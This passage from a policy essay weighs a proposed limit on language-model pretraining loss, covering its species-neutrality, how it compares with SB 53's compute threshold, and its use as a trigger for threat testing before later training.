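The estimate comes from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move people and computing power to other methods, which could push the fixed-loss rate above 6.9 points. Or the rate might drop because those methods stop producing gains without better pretrained models to work on. Ivanov is also unsure whether results from open models apply to the leading companies' private ones. So 52% is a useful first estimate of what a limit would leave untouched, but a weak forecast of what would happen after companies adopted one.

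Larsen and colleagues think a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI down. One of their doubts is that existing pretrained models may already be strong enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Another is that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use, so progress could catch up quickly if the limit ended or someone stole the methods.

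They would still support the limit, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain time and developers could amend it later. They already think AI progress should slow down now, for reasons such as poor security and inadequate control, so for them the measure only has to slow progress, even if no particular loss is dangerous.

### Is predicting human code species-neutral?

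Perplexity meets the definition of a species-neutral measure because its formula doesn't include human or animal performance. But OpenAI uses the kind of text that programmers write, so a model scores better on the test if it is familiar with what people write.

Evo 2, the model that designs virus genomes, would presumably predict computer code very badly. An evaluator could measure its loss on DNA instead, but that loss would not be comparable to a loss on code. Guessing evenly among four DNA letters gives a loss of 1.39 per letter, while guessing evenly among 100,000 possible tokens gives 11.5 per token. A limit of 0.70 chosen for code therefore can't be used to decide which DNA models to restrict.

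Among language models, the choice of text seems to matter less. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's graph uses code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov tried code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture and got much the same main result from each. For models that learned from human writing, perplexity may therefore be fairly neutral between the subjects people write about, but this finding can't be extended to a system trained very differently.

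The examples that give the scale its meaning also rely on comparison with people. OpenAI's loss of 0.76 is notable because a model at that level started producing major results in mathematics, and a result is major partly because human mathematicians hadn't managed it. Without such comparisons, 0.76 would only measure how well the model compresses files.

A limit on loss has an advantage over the species-neutral limit in California's SB 53, which is 10^26 operations of training. According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. Better methods had reduced the computing power they needed. A limit on loss would take those methods into account, because loss measures what pretraining achieved instead of how much computing went into it.

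### Connecting a loss value with a danger

OpenAI learned what its models could do at 0.91 and 0.76 after it had trained them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 also extends a trend without specifying any ability. It is a reason to expect new abilities, but not evidence of whether they will help people make weapons, develop medicines or write software.

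A model can also improve greatly at a narrow but hazardous skill while its average loss barely changes. Suppose that only one token in 1,000 depends on recognising security flaws, and that a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by 0.0045, compared with the 0.15 difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. An evaluator watching the average would probably miss the improvement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its set of held-out code is small, which makes such a change even harder to detect.

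To link a loss value to a danger, developers would have to test models near that value on specific threats, such as the hard step in a plan to attack a hospital. They would also have to repeat the tests after each round of later training, because GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but very different abilities. The evidence of danger would then come from the threat tests, and developers would use the loss to decide when to run them.

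A perplexity limit would still be useful as a trigger for testing. A company could agree to pause when a model's loss on computer code reaches 0.70 during pretraining, run every threat test it has, and let outsiders look for abilities that nobody had listed. The pause would come before later training and before anyone used the model as an agent. Narrow systems would need a different trigger, since software that only designs molecules has no loss on computer code to measure.
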